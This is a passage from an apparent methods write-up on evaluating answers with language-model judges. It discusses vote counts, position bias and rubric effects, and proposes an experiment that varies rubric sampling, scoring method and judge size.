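The number of votes needed depends strongly on how close the question is, so an average is a poor guide. If a judge prefers one answer 90% of the time, the majority of three independent votes will match that preference 97% of the time. If it prefers one answer only 55% of the time, a 95% chance of a matching majority takes about 270 votes, and it makes more sense to report a tie. A developer could start with a few votes on every question and add more only where those votes disagree.

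The answers in this study were hard to separate, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so an ordinary test may need fewer votes. The study also randomised the order of the answers, which mixes position bias with judge noise. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent for a given order, but randomising the order would split its votes about evenly between the two answers. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on one question split evenly even at temperature zero. The paper attributes this to small computational differences between calls, but position bias could also explain it.

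All these figures use the judge's own majority verdict as the target, and that verdict may be wrong. It can also depend on the prompt's wording. When the study reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority winner changed in 5 of 20 cases. More votes under the original wording would not have revealed this.

### An experiment to separate the effects

No study discussed so far varies rubric decoding, scoring decoding and judge size together. Gerek and colleagues generated several rubrics but used one judge. Jung and colleagues varied model size and temperature but kept the scoring criteria fixed. Zhu designed a study that scores each answer under different wordings of the scoring instruction, but tested the design only in simulation.

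These factors could well affect one another. Yang and colleagues kept their rubrics fixed and changed the model that applied them. Four of the judges ranged from 67.3% to 77.7% accuracy on JudgeBench with rubrics written in one step, but only from 78.8% to 80.8% with rubrics from the longer search. Rubric quality affected some judges' accuracy much more than others', so results from one judge may not apply to another.

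A suitable experiment could use 200 questions with four answers each, and these conditions:

| Factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Eight sampled at temperature 1, and one written greedily |
| Scoring | One greedy judgment, and eight sampled judgments averaged |
| Judge | Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters |

One separate model should write all the rubrics. Otherwise a larger judge might do better only because it wrote better criteria. The three judges come from one family, and none is a mixture of experts, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate. Each judge should do the same amount of reasoning in greedy and sampled scoring, to avoid the uncertainty in the RAR² comparison. The developer should run the greedy condition twice on a sample of answers to check that the server returns the same outputs both times.

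At least two experts should score every answer independently, without seeing the generated rubrics. Their agreement would show how closely any judge could be expected to match them. About half of the questions should have known correct answers, because judge size seems to matter most for those questions.

The design needs 194,400 judgments, which would cost about $970 at half a cent each. The experts' 1,600 scores would probably cost more.

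Using separate rubrics for each question makes the variance estimates far more precise. In Zhu's simulation, all answers shared the same three wordings. The estimated variance between wordings averaged 0.177 across simulated studies, with a standard deviation of 0.183, so a single study of that kind gives little information about that variance. Eight rubrics for each of 200 questions give 1,400 independent pieces of information about the average variance between rubrics, and the error is roughly 4% if the scores are close to normally distributed.

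A developer can also use the eight rubrics to test the budget above directly, by splitting them into two sets of four, averaging the scores in each set, and checking whether the two averages differ by as much as the formula predicts. The same data would also let the developer estimate the interaction separately from the rubric effect for each judge size. Comparing greedy scores with averaged scores under identical rubrics would measure d, and comparing both with the experts' scores would show which kind of score is closer to human judgment.
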